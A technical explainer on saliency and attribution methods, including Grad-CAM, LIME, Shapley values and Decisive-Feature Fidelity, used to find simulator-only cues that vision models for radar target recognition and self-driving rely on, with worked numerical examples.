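$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

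In the levelling-off example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by $2 - 0$ gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by a sum, which usually comes within 5 percent of the integral with 20 to 300 steps. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the sum needs more steps.

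Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. This causes a serious problem for simulated images. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 wherever the image equals the baseline, so a perfectly black simulated background receives no attribution, even if the network depends on its blackness. A baseline with the brightness of measured ground would make that factor non-zero, but the map would then explain why the image gets a different output from a plain patch of ordinary ground. The choice of baseline also matters for photographs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, cite earlier work in which the maps changed considerably with the baseline colour.

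The straight path from the baseline to the image is also a choice. With a black baseline, it passes through dimmed copies of the image, which may be unlike anything in the training set. Other paths preserve completeness but divide the total differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores an alternative.

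### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), builds its explanation from the last of these stacks. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The method averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, forms the weighted sum and sets negative values to zero:

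$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical grid sizes of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels across. A thin seam between a vehicle and the ground would fall into the same cell as parts of both. The paper's variant sharpens the maps by multiplying them by finer grids from earlier layers, up to 56 × 56.

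Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which removes all evidence against the class. If an artefact pushes a network away from the right answer, the map for the right answer will not show it, so the engineer also has to compute the map for the wrong answer.

Grad-CAM causes a less obvious problem by using one weight for a whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with activation 1, but the output depends only on the left one, so the gradients are 2 and 0. The average weight is 1, and Grad-CAM assigns 1 to both positions. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau demonstrated this on a realistic network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They cut the connections from the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, so that nothing there could affect the output. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects in that area. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies the activation at each position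 by its own gradient, assigned nothing to it. In a radar image, the same fault could make a background that the model ignores look important.

### Occlusion

Occlusion requires no gradients. A program covers a small square of the image, records the drop in output, and repeats this until the square has covered every part. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a grey square in this way to check whether a classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) writes the procedure as a sum over masks $m_k$, which are 0 inside the $k$-th square and 1 elsewhere:

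$$H = \sum_k (1 - m_k)\left(1 - \frac{f(x \odot m_k)}{f(x)}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This version blackens the square, and a final division makes the map add up to 1.

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that occlusion works without access to the network's structure, weights or gradients. An engineer can therefore use it on a classifier that a supplier delivers as a sealed program. Occlusion takes more computing time than Grad-CAM, which needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass. Moving a 16-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224-pixel image takes 27 × 27 = 729 runs. The square's size sets the resolution and also affects the result, because a small square may leave enough of a cue visible for the output to stay the same, and a large one may cover two cues at once.

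### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many parts of the image at once, in random combinations, and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what its standard image version computes. The steps are these:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the image into $d$ superpixels, patches of pixels with similar colour or brightness. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, photographs gave about 60 on average.
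2. The program draws random masks $z_1, \dots, z_n$, by default 1,000 of them. Each mask has one entry per superpixel, which is 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
3. For each mask it makes an altered copy of the image, replacing each hidden superpixel with a fill. The default fill is the superpixel's own mean colour.
4. The network computes its output $y_i$ for each copy.
5. Each copy receives a weight that depends on its number $s$ of hidden superpixels:
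$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$
6. The program chooses the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that minimise
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

Copies closer to the original get larger weights. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has weight 0.98, one with half hidden has 0.50, and one with all hidden has 0.0003. The last term of the fit is a small penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect with 1,000 copies. The software usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. It can also show superpixels with negative coefficients, which lower the output, in another colour.

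For the radar image, let $t$, $s$ and $b$ be 1 when the target, shadow and background are visible and 0 when they are hidden. Suppose the output is

$$f = 0.10 + 0.20\,t + 0.05\,s + 0.60\,b.$$

With three regions there are only eight masks, so the program can run all of them.

| Target | Shadow | Background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.30 |
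| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.15 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.70 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.35 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.90 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.75 |
| visible | visible | visible | 0.95 |

If all masks have equal weight and $\lambda = 0$, a region's coefficient is the mean output with the region visible minus the mean output with it hidden. This is 0.825 − 0.225 = 0.60 for the background, 0.625 − 0.425 = 0.20 for the target, and 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 for the shadow. The intercept is 0.10. The fit passes exactly through all eight outputs, so LIME's proximity weights would give the same coefficients.

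An engineer could conclude from the eight outputs alone that the background counts three times as much as the target in this image, which would be suspicious in a vehicle classifier.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise disturbs how superpixels form, and lets the user draw them by hand. Measured radar images are grainy all over, so fixed regions for target, shadow and background are often safer. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure based on LIME to examine how target features and irrelevant background affect a radar classifier.

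### Redundant cues

Now let the network find sufficient evidence in either place. The output is 0.9 if the target or the background is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding the background alone changes nothing, and neither does hiding the target alone, so occlusion assigns both of them zero. An equally weighted linear fit over the four masks gives the target a coefficient of

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9}{2} - \frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} = 0.4,$$

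and the background the same, with an intercept of 0.3.

| Visible regions | Network's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Target and background | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Target only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Background only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The zeros from occlusion correctly show that the output doesn't change when one region is removed and everything else stays the same, but they don't show that the network ignores the background. On measured images, where the background looks different, this network may still do well as long as the target resembles the simulated one. If the target also looks unfamiliar, neither region provides reliable evidence, and the output can drop sharply. Testing one region at a time on simulated images would not reveal this risk.

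The coefficients of 0.4 show that both regions can matter, but not how. A network that outputs 0.9 only when both regions are visible, and 0.1 otherwise, also has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4, though hiding either region now lowers the output to 0.1. In both cases the linear fit misses every output by 0.2. This misfit shows that the regions' effects do not simply add up, but only the outputs for the individual altered copies show whether one region can replace the other. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies, which would at least flag such cases.

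LIME's default weights can hide the redundancy again. With only two regions, the mask that hides both has a weight of 0.0003, so the fit almost ignores the one copy in which the output drops, and each coefficient falls from 0.4 to about 0.0008. The problem is much smaller with 60 superpixels, because both redundant superpixels are missing from about a quarter of the copies and those copies have ordinary weights. The coefficients then stay close to 0.4. It is therefore better to weight the masks equally when using two or three hand-drawn regions instead of superpixels.

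Finer regions can also split a cue across many superpixels, which shrinks each coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when a detector responds only if all of $p$ superpixels are present, each gets a coefficient of roughly $1/2^{p-1}$ times the change in output. The same formula holds when any one of the $p$ superpixels is enough. If a background cue repeats in ten superpixels and any of them can raise the output from 0.1 to 0.9, each coefficient is 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Merging the ten into one region would give that region a coefficient of 0.8.

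When two cues are redundant, gradient methods may credit only one of them. If $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and the input is $(3, 1)$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ along the entire path. Both methods give $x_2$ zero attribution, although $x_2$ alone would raise the output from 0 to 1.

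### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Here the regions are the players, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. One reveals the regions one after another, notes how much the output changes when region $i$ appears, and averages this change over all possible orders. With $N$ as the set of all regions,

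$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the additive example, each region adds the same amount in every order, so the Shapley values are again 0.20, 0.05 and 0.60. In the redundant example, the first region to appear adds 0.8 and the next adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full image and its output for the fully hidden one.

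To separate redundant regions from regions that need each other, one can compute an interaction. For two regions alone it is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

This equals −0.8 (0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1) when either region alone is enough, and +0.8 (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1) when the network needs both.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied both quantities to target, shadow and clutter in measured radar images of vehicles. Clutter's share of the Shapley values ranged from 27 to 50 percent across eight networks. The networks at the ends of that range had almost the same test accuracy, 97.2 and 98.2 percent, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. The interaction between clutter and target was positive in all eight, which suggests that the networks mostly combined the two rather than using one as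 a backup for the other.

Three regions require only eight runs of the network per image, but each additional region doubles that number. Exact calculation for single pixels is impossible in practice, so software estimates the values from samples. *IRASNet* (2024) uses these pixel-level estimates, known as SHAP values, on radar images and compares their absolute values across target, shadow and clutter. Absolute values show how strongly each region matters, but not whether it counts for or against the class. Shapley calculations also have to include masks that hide nearly the whole image, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar images distort the results.

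### Counterfactual maps

A counterfactual map shows the smallest change that would shift the output. One version searches over all changes $\delta$ to the pixels:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a different class}.$$

The two-feature classifier gives a vehicle with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ a score of 10. The shortest path to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, is to subtract 1 from $x_1$ and 3 from $x_2$. The map would show three times as much change in the artefact as in the vehicle feature.

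Another version searches for a mask. With a fill image $\tilde x$ and mask values $m_u$ between 0 and 1, it minimises

$$f\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot\tilde x\big) + \lambda\sum_u (1 - m_u),$$

so it lowers the output while hiding as little as possible. Jain and colleagues cite earlier methods of this sort, one of which looked for the smallest regions of radiology images that a diagnosis depended on.

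Mask searches are useful for redundant cues because they can hide several regions together. In the redundant example, the search has to hide both the target and the background to lower the output, so it finds both. In the additive example with a decision threshold of 0.5, hiding the background alone changes the decision, since the output falls to 0.35. Hiding the target and shadow together leaves the output at 0.70, which is still above the threshold.

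When the network needs both regions, there are two equally small answers, and the search returns whichever it happens to reach. The pixel version has a worse problem, because the smallest change to the pixels is often a scattering of tiny changes that alters the network's output without changing anything a person would notice. Sundararajan and colleagues mention images manipulated in this way as unsuitable baselines. Useful searches therefore need extra restrictions, such as requiring the change to be smooth or to produce an image that the simulator could have rendered.

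### Cues spread over the whole image

The table compares what the methods offer to someone looking for a simulator-only cue.

| Method | Finest location | Sign | Needs the weights | Cue spread over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | Pixel | Yes | Yes | Scattered speckle, or nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Yes | Yes | Speckle, or nothing where image equals baseline |
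| Grad-CAM | Grid cell | Positive only | Yes | A broad glow at most |
| Occlusion | Size of the square | Yes | No | Small changes everywhere |
| LIME | Superpixel | Yes | No | Small, similar coefficients |
| Shapley values | Chosen region | Yes | No | Shares spread over all regions |
| Counterfactual map | Pixel or mask | Direction of change | Usually | Only if the search may alter the whole image |

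The last column is the weakest. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels every sepia-toned picture as retro. No combination of visible and hidden superpixels can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. Noise level and frequency content are similar cues.

Explanation maps can completely miss a network's dependence on noise. Suppose the output depends on the noise power in a stretch of flat ground, $V = \frac{1}{D}\sum_u (x_u - \mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean brightness and $D$ is here the number of pixels in that stretch. The derivative of $V$ with respect to a pixel is $2(x_u - \mu)/D$. On a noisy image, the gradient map is a faint copy of the noise, positive at bright specks and negative at dark ones. On a noiseless simulated image, every $x_u$ equals $\mu$, so the map is zero everywhere even though the network depends on the absence of noise. SmoothGrad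 averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the positive and negative values cancel. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives zero, because a dimmed copy of flat ground is still flat. LIME replaces each patch with its mean colour, which leaves a flat patch unchanged.

The fitting step in LIME, however, doesn't require the switches to be regions. One switch could add noise at the level of a real sensor, another could blur the image slightly, and a third could remove a band of spatial frequencies. The program would run the network on all combinations and fit the same linear model. The coefficients would measure the effect of each property without tying it to a location in the image.

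### The fill value of a mask

A network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. The output then depends on the replacement values as well as the loss of the region. Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on them. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, presumably because the black squares resembled them. With a quarter of the image hidden, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

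The fill colour also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations of ResNet-50's predictions with eight fill colours, and the regions ranked highest under one colour agreed with those ranked highest under another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

Occlusion maps are especially likely to mislead when a network was trained on clean simulated images. Photographs contain flat patches, clutter and many kinds of hard edges, while a simple simulator may produce only one ground texture. Suppose the background was exactly 0 in every training image. A linear classifier's weights on the background pixels then keep their random initial values, as with the feature $x_3$ earlier. A grey square placed on this background shifts the score by the grey value times the sum of the random weights it covers. The occlusion map can therefore show the background as important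 even though the classifier learned nothing about it.

A black fill causes the opposite error. It leaves the black background unchanged, so the map is zero there even if the network depends on the darkness. Over the vehicle, a black fill looks like a shadow. Li, Yang and colleagues avoided this in their radar study by filling hidden regions with weak random noise, which did not resemble the target, shadow or clutter. However, this texture was not in the network's training data either.

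Jain and colleagues offer two remedies. Vision transformers, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, can simply leave out the hidden patches, so no fill is needed. For convolutional networks, they retrained the model on images with half the patches removed at random, after which masking disturbed it far less. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different cues from the original model, whose errors on measured images prompted the investigation.

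If the model has to stay frozen, the fill can still be made to resemble its training images more closely. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a technique that estimates the hidden pixels from their surroundings and adds a little noise. The fill can also be taken from another image by the same simulator, which supplies a familiar texture but may leave a seam around the patch. An engineer can also repeat the calculation with several fills. If a region stands out with black, grey and ground taken from another image, the fill is probably not the reason. If it stands out with only one of them, it may do so because of that fill.

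## From a highlighted region to a confirmed cue

A bright region on an explanation map is only a reason for suspicion. If the map of a simulated radar image is brightest on the ground beside the vehicle, the network may depend on the ground, or the fill colour may have produced the brightness. Even if the network does depend on the ground, measured ground may look much the same, in which case this dependence does not explain errors on measured images. An engineer can settle the matter in five steps:

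1. Freeze the model and compute maps of simulated and measured images, using the same method and settings for both.
2. Compare the two sets of maps, and pick out regions that matter more in one kind of image or that should not matter at all.
3. Name a candidate cue in such a region, precisely enough that someone could erase it or draw it. "The background" is too vague, whereas "the ground has no speckle" is precise enough.
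4. Check whether measured images contain the cue, and whether it predicts the label there.
5. Remove the cue from simulated images or insert it into measured ones, run the frozen model again, and see whether the output changes.

### Why a cue has to pass two tests

A simulator-only cue can explain errors on measured images only if the model uses the cue and either the cue or its link to the label is missing from those images. Step 4 tests whether the cue or the link is missing, and step 5 tests whether the model uses the cue.

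An engineer who tests only whether the network uses a cue will flag much legitimate evidence. For example, erasing a vehicle's outline changes the output of any good vehicle classifier, but vehicles in measured images have outlines too. Simulated and measured images also differ in many ways, and a given network may ignore most of them, so testing only whether a cue is missing from measured images will flag differences that don't affect the network's output.

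A cue that passes both tests may still not cause the errors. The earlier two-feature classifier, with score $x_1 + 3x_2$, depended on the artefact $x_2$. This dependence made it less accurate than a rule without the artefact when $x_2$ was always −3 on measured images, but not when $x_2$ was always 0. An edit can distinguish these cases, because setting $x_2$ to 0 in every measured image raises accuracy from 50 to 84 percent in the first case and changes nothing in the second.

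The edit has to use a value that favours neither class. If the engineer inserted the artefact as the simulator draws it, still linked to the label, accuracy would rise to 99.9 percent in both cases, because the edit would reveal the label to the classifier. That result would prove that the model uses the artefact, but not that depending on it is harmful.

### Comparing maps by eye and by region

Researchers often compare maps just by looking at them. In *Unreal Robotics Lab*, Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues (2025) photographed a hallway with a traffic cone, rebuilt the scene in their robot simulator and computed maps of both pictures for two image networks. All the maps highlighted the cone and the end of the corridor, and the researchers took this as a sign that the simulation was realistic. However, this was only one scene, and the networks had been trained on real-world data, so they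 could not have learned cues from this simulator. A coarse map can also highlight the cone in both pictures even if the network responds to different features of it in each.

A simple number makes such comparisons less subjective. Let $M_u \ge 0$ be the map's value at pixel $u$, $R$ a region, $|R|$ its number of pixels and $D$ the number of pixels in the image. The region's share of the map, divided by its share of the area, is

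$$r(R) = \frac{\sum_{u\in R} M_u \,\big/\, \sum_{u} M_u}{|R|/D}.$$

An evenly spread map gives every region a ratio of map share to area share of 1. Suppose the ground covers 80 percent of a radar image and holds 60 percent of the map, while the vehicle covers 10 percent and holds 35 percent. The ratios are 0.75 for the ground and 3.5 for the vehicle. The ground still holds more of the map, so it is best to report the map shares as well. If a map has both positive and negative values, one can compute the shares from absolute values.

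Another option is to compute one similarity score for the whole map. *REALM* (2025), a test of robot-control models in simulation, replayed a real robot's movements in a simulator and compared the control model π0's attention maps on the real and simulated videos. Attention maps show how strongly the model draws on each image patch. Their average cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means that two maps are proportional to each other. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated maps whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75, although unrelated maps with a few sharp peaks would score much lower. A better baseline would be the similarity between maps of two real recordings of the same task.

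### Decisive-Feature Fidelity

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, developed a measure of this kind for testing self-driving software. They were concerned that a steering model might give a measured scene and its simulated copy the same angle, but for different reasons. Their measure, Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), is the distance between the model's maps of two paired images, so a lower value means a closer match, despite the name.

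Their original maps were counterfactual maps from a mask search. A longer study, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), changes the pixels directly instead. Let $s(x)$ be a single number that summarises the model's output for image $x$, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel is drivable road. The search looks for an altered image $x'$ whose output is close to a target $s_{\text{tgt}}$. The target differs from $s(x)$ by 0.1, in the direction away from the model's current decision. At step $t$ the search tries to reduce

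$$J_t(x') = \big(s(x') - s_{\text{tgt}}\big)^2 + w_t\,\text{mean}\,|x' - x| + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x').$$

The first term moves the output towards the target, and the second penalises changes to the image. $\text{TV}$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth images. The search takes 80 steps for the steering model and 60 for the others. The weight $w_t$ starts at 0.1 and, halfway through the search, rises to 0.5 for the steering model and 0.3 for the others, while $\lambda$ is 0.001.

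Among the altered images that achieve at least 80 percent of the intended change in output, the program picks the one that differs least from the original. Call it $x^\star$. If no image gets that far, the program takes the one with the largest change in output. The map is the absolute change in each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |x^\star_c - x_c|.$$

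The program averages this map within the cells of a 16-by-16 grid, which gives $\tilde M$. For a measured image $x_r$ and its simulated partner $x_s$,

$$\text{DFF}(x_r, x_s) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M(x_r)_p - \tilde M(x_s)_p\big)^2.$$

Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a DFF of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.01 per cell. On a driving image 1,248 pixels wide, each cell is 78 pixels across. A slight misalignment between the paired images therefore matters little, but the grid is too coarse to separate a thin seam from its surroundings.

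DFF rises when the important regions move, but also when they stay in place and reaching the target takes a larger change. Dividing each map by its sum before comparing the maps isolates the movement. The smoothness term may add another difference, because measured images are often rougher than simulated ones. The term applies to the whole altered image, so it somewhat favors smoothing rough texture, even where that texture doesn't affect the model's output.

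A low DFF does not rule out a simulator-only cue. For the score $x_1 + 3x_2$, the smallest change that lowers the output by 0.1 is to reduce $x_2$ by about 0.033 and leave $x_1$ alone. Ignoring the smoothness term and the limits on pixel values, this holds for every image, so every image gets the same map and DFF is 0 even when measured images lack the artefact entirely. DFF responds only to differences in the model's sensitivity between the two images. Deep networks are not linear, so their sensitivity usually does differ, but not necessarily because of the missing cue.

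Safaei and colleagues pass a pair if its distance, DFF, falls below a threshold set at the 90th or 95th percentile of a calibration set of pairs. By construction, 90 or 95 percent of the calibration pairs pass, even if the model treats every simulated image wrongly. The threshold can therefore be used to find unusual pairs, but not to show that the simulator is adequate.

### Grouping the map by kind of object

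A DFF value does not identify what changed in the scene. The concept version, C-DFF, from Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, groups the map by kind of object. A separate network labels each cell of the grid with one of $K = 19$ classes, such as road, building or sky. If $A_k(x)$ is the number of cells with label $k$ and $B_k(x)$ the sum of the map over those cells, the importance of class $k$ is

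$$c_k(x) = \frac{B_k(x)}{\max(1, A_k(x))}.$$

This is the average map value per cell. The distance and the shift for each class are

$$\text{C-DFF}(x_r, x_s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k(x_r) - c_k(x_s)\big)^2, \qquad \Delta c_k = c_k(x_s) - c_k(x_r).$$

Suppose the sky fills 40 cells in both images, and the map's values in those cells add up to 0.2 in the measured image and 0.8 in the simulated one. Dividing by 40 gives the sky an importance of 0.005 in the measured image and 0.020 in the simulated one, so its shift is +0.015. A positive shift means that the class matters more in the simulated image.

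Safaei and colleagues worked with 2,126 pairs from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings made in Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of the same drives in a simulator, frame by frame. They examined three frozen models. One predicts a steering angle, and the other two are parts of a driving network called YOLOP, which mark the drivable area and the lane lines. The largest average shifts were these:

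| Model | More important in simulated images | Less important in simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Terrain, wall, sky | Traffic sign, truck, building |
| Drivable area | Car, pole, wall | Building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | Wall, sky | Terrain, fence, traffic sign |

If a lane detector is more sensitive to the sky in simulated images, an engineer can start by investigating the sky. The steering row is less reliable than the others. In 50 searches on simulated images, the steering search missed its target output by a median of 0.40, although the intended change was only 0.1. The median misses for the other two models were below 0.01.

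The labels can also create false shifts. If the labelling network misses a fence in the simulated image, the fence's importance is recorded as 0 and appears to have dropped, even though the driving model may treat the fence as before. Classes that fill only a few cells, such as riders, give noisy values for the same reason. None of the three driving models was trained on Virtual KITTI, so these shifts show how the models react to simulated images, not which cues they learned from a simulator.

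### Do matching outputs mean matching maps?

Comparing maps is necessary only if a model's outputs on paired images can agree while its maps differ. The longer study tested whether this happens, using the same three models and 96 measured KITTI images from three scenes. Safaei and colleagues paired these with generated images rather than direct simulator output. They trained ten versions of an image generator to turn the Virtual KITTI label maps into images in the style of Virtual KITTI, and included map distances in the training goal for some versions. Each measured image therefore had ten generated partners, which gave 2,880 comparisons across the three models.

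The table shows rank correlations between DFF and other measures, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If matching outputs implied matching maps, the correlations in the first two rows would be strongly negative.

| Rank correlation of DFF with | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, 96 pairs | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Output agreement, 60 pairs from two other scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
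| Visual similarity to the rendered original, the same 60 pairs | +0.05 | −0.41 | −0.01 |
| The same distance computed from gradient maps, the same 60 pairs | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.11 |

Output agreement predicted map distance poorly for all three models. For steering, pairs with closer outputs had slightly larger map distances. In the first paper, which used the mask-based maps and a different set of pairs, the correlations were similarly weak, at −0.21, −0.09 and +0.13. A learned measure of visual similarity and the distance between the models' internal features were little better as predictors, with correlations no stronger than 0.22. The clearest exception is the drivable-area model on the two other scenes, where generated images that looked more like the rendered originals produced closer maps.

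The last row makes the result harder to interpret. For steering and lane lines, two ways of computing maps hardly agree on which pairs are far apart. If map distance depends mostly on the method, it will correlate weakly with everything, including output agreement. Chance variation in the search does not explain the disagreement, because five searches from different starting points gave similar maps. The drivable-area result is the most credible of the three, since both kinds of map agree there. However, DFF for that model mostly reflects how much the image has to change rather than where. When the researchers removed differences in size and compared only location, the correlations with output agreement barely changed.

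The benchmark also contained few of the cases that motivated it. Average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, on scales where 1 is perfect. In most comparisons the outputs differed, so the model could not have reached the same answer in two ways. Safaei and colleagues found 426 comparisons, or 14.8 percent, that ranked high on appearance and output agreement but low on map agreement. If the two rankings had been unrelated, about 13.5 percent would have met the same criteria, or roughly 37 fewer comparisons. The method is therefore more useful for finding cases to inspect than for showing that such mismatches are common.

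Safaei and colleagues' results cover one pair of datasets, a single camera and individual frames. They would hold back or investigate simulated evidence when the distance is high, but would not treat a low distance as proof of safety. Computing time is not an obstacle, since one map takes about a second on a graphics processor.

### A test with a planted cue

Weak correlations do not show that DFF can detect a wrong cue when there is one. As a positive control, Safaei and colleagues planted a cue themselves. They put a small patch in the top left corner of driving images, with a brightness that encoded the steering angle, and trained two copies of the steering model:

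- For one copy, they broke the link between the road and the correct angle, so that only the patch predicted it. Its output afterwards followed the patch almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, and hardly changed when the road did.
- For the other copy, they made the patch uninformative, so that the model had to keep using the road.

They then took 60 new frames and set the patch to encode the original model's answer. Both copies now scored 0.66 for agreement with the original model, so output agreement could not distinguish them.

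The maps distinguished the two copies. The patch covered 4.9 percent of the frame. Its share of the map, divided by its share of the area, was 3.5 for the patch-reliant copy, 0.9 for the original model and 0.7 for the road-reliant copy. In every frame, this ratio was more than twice as high for the patch-reliant copy as for the road-reliant copy. The patch-reliant copy's maps were also 2.1 times as far from the original model's maps as the road-reliant copy's were.

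A cue's share of the map can be much smaller than its influence on the output. The patch covered 4.9 percent of the area and, at a ratio of 3.5, held only about 17 percent of the map's total, yet the model depended almost entirely on it.

Another limit is that the test compared different models on the same image, whereas a diagnosis compares one model on two images. The patch was also in a corner that a road-based map would mostly avoid, which makes it easier to find than a cue on the road surface. A similar construction failed for the two YOLOP models. An earlier attempt to plant a cue in the generated images produced no significant rise in either distance, which the researchers attribute to the simplified search they used to plant it. The control therefore supports only the steering model's maps, and only for one conspicuous local cue.

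### Checking that measured images lack the cue

Once an engineer has identified a candidate cue, the simplest check is to measure it. If the suspected cue is ground without speckle, the engineer can compare the standard deviation of ground brightness across a few hundred simulated and measured images. A cue can also occur in both kinds of image but predict the label in only one, so it also helps to check how well the cue alone predicts the class on labelled measured images. Radar researchers do something similar when they test classifiers on the background or the target alone.

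If the engineer has no candidate, a domain classifier can suggest some. This is a network trained to tell simulated images from measured ones. With equal numbers of both, the ideal domain classifier outputs

$$d(x) = \frac{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x) + p_{\text{real}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ describe how often each source produces image $x$. If its accuracy on new images stays near 50 percent, it has found no difference. If the accuracy is high, an explanation map of the domain classifier shows where it found one.

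In *CARLA2Real*, Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025) did this for the driving simulator CARLA. Their tool uses a network to restyle CARLA's pictures to look like Cityscapes, a collection of German street photographs. The network also receives the renderer's data on depth, surfaces and materials, which helps it leave objects intact. They trained classifiers to sort images into seven sources: the original pictures from two CARLA towns, two restyled versions of each, and Cityscapes. Before training, they removed the camera car's bonnet, which is visible in every Cityscapes photograph. Otherwise the classifiers could have recognised Cityscapes by the bonnet without learning anything about rendering quality.

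They then computed Grad-CAM maps for one of the classifiers. The maps highlighted a few small areas for the original CARLA classes, but spread over people, plants, roads and cars for the classes restyled by CARLA2Real. Pasios and Nikolaidis conclude that a large gap lets the classifier classify an image from a small part of it, while a smaller gap forces it to use more of the scene.

This evidence is thin, with maps for only two pictures, both Cityscapes photographs. The maps therefore show which parts of a real street count as evidence for "CARLA", and Grad-CAM discards evidence against a class. Maps of the simulated pictures would be more useful for finding rendering flaws.

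A domain classifier also has a different task from the model under investigation. It learns to use whatever features separate the two sources, and the task model may not use those features. The CARLA2Real study hints that a network not trained to separate the sources may respond little to their differences. Pasios and Nikolaidis measured the similarity between Cityscapes and pictures from the more detailed town, before and after restyling the pictures. The similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when they used features of a network trained to separate the sources, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 when they used features of the same network before that training.

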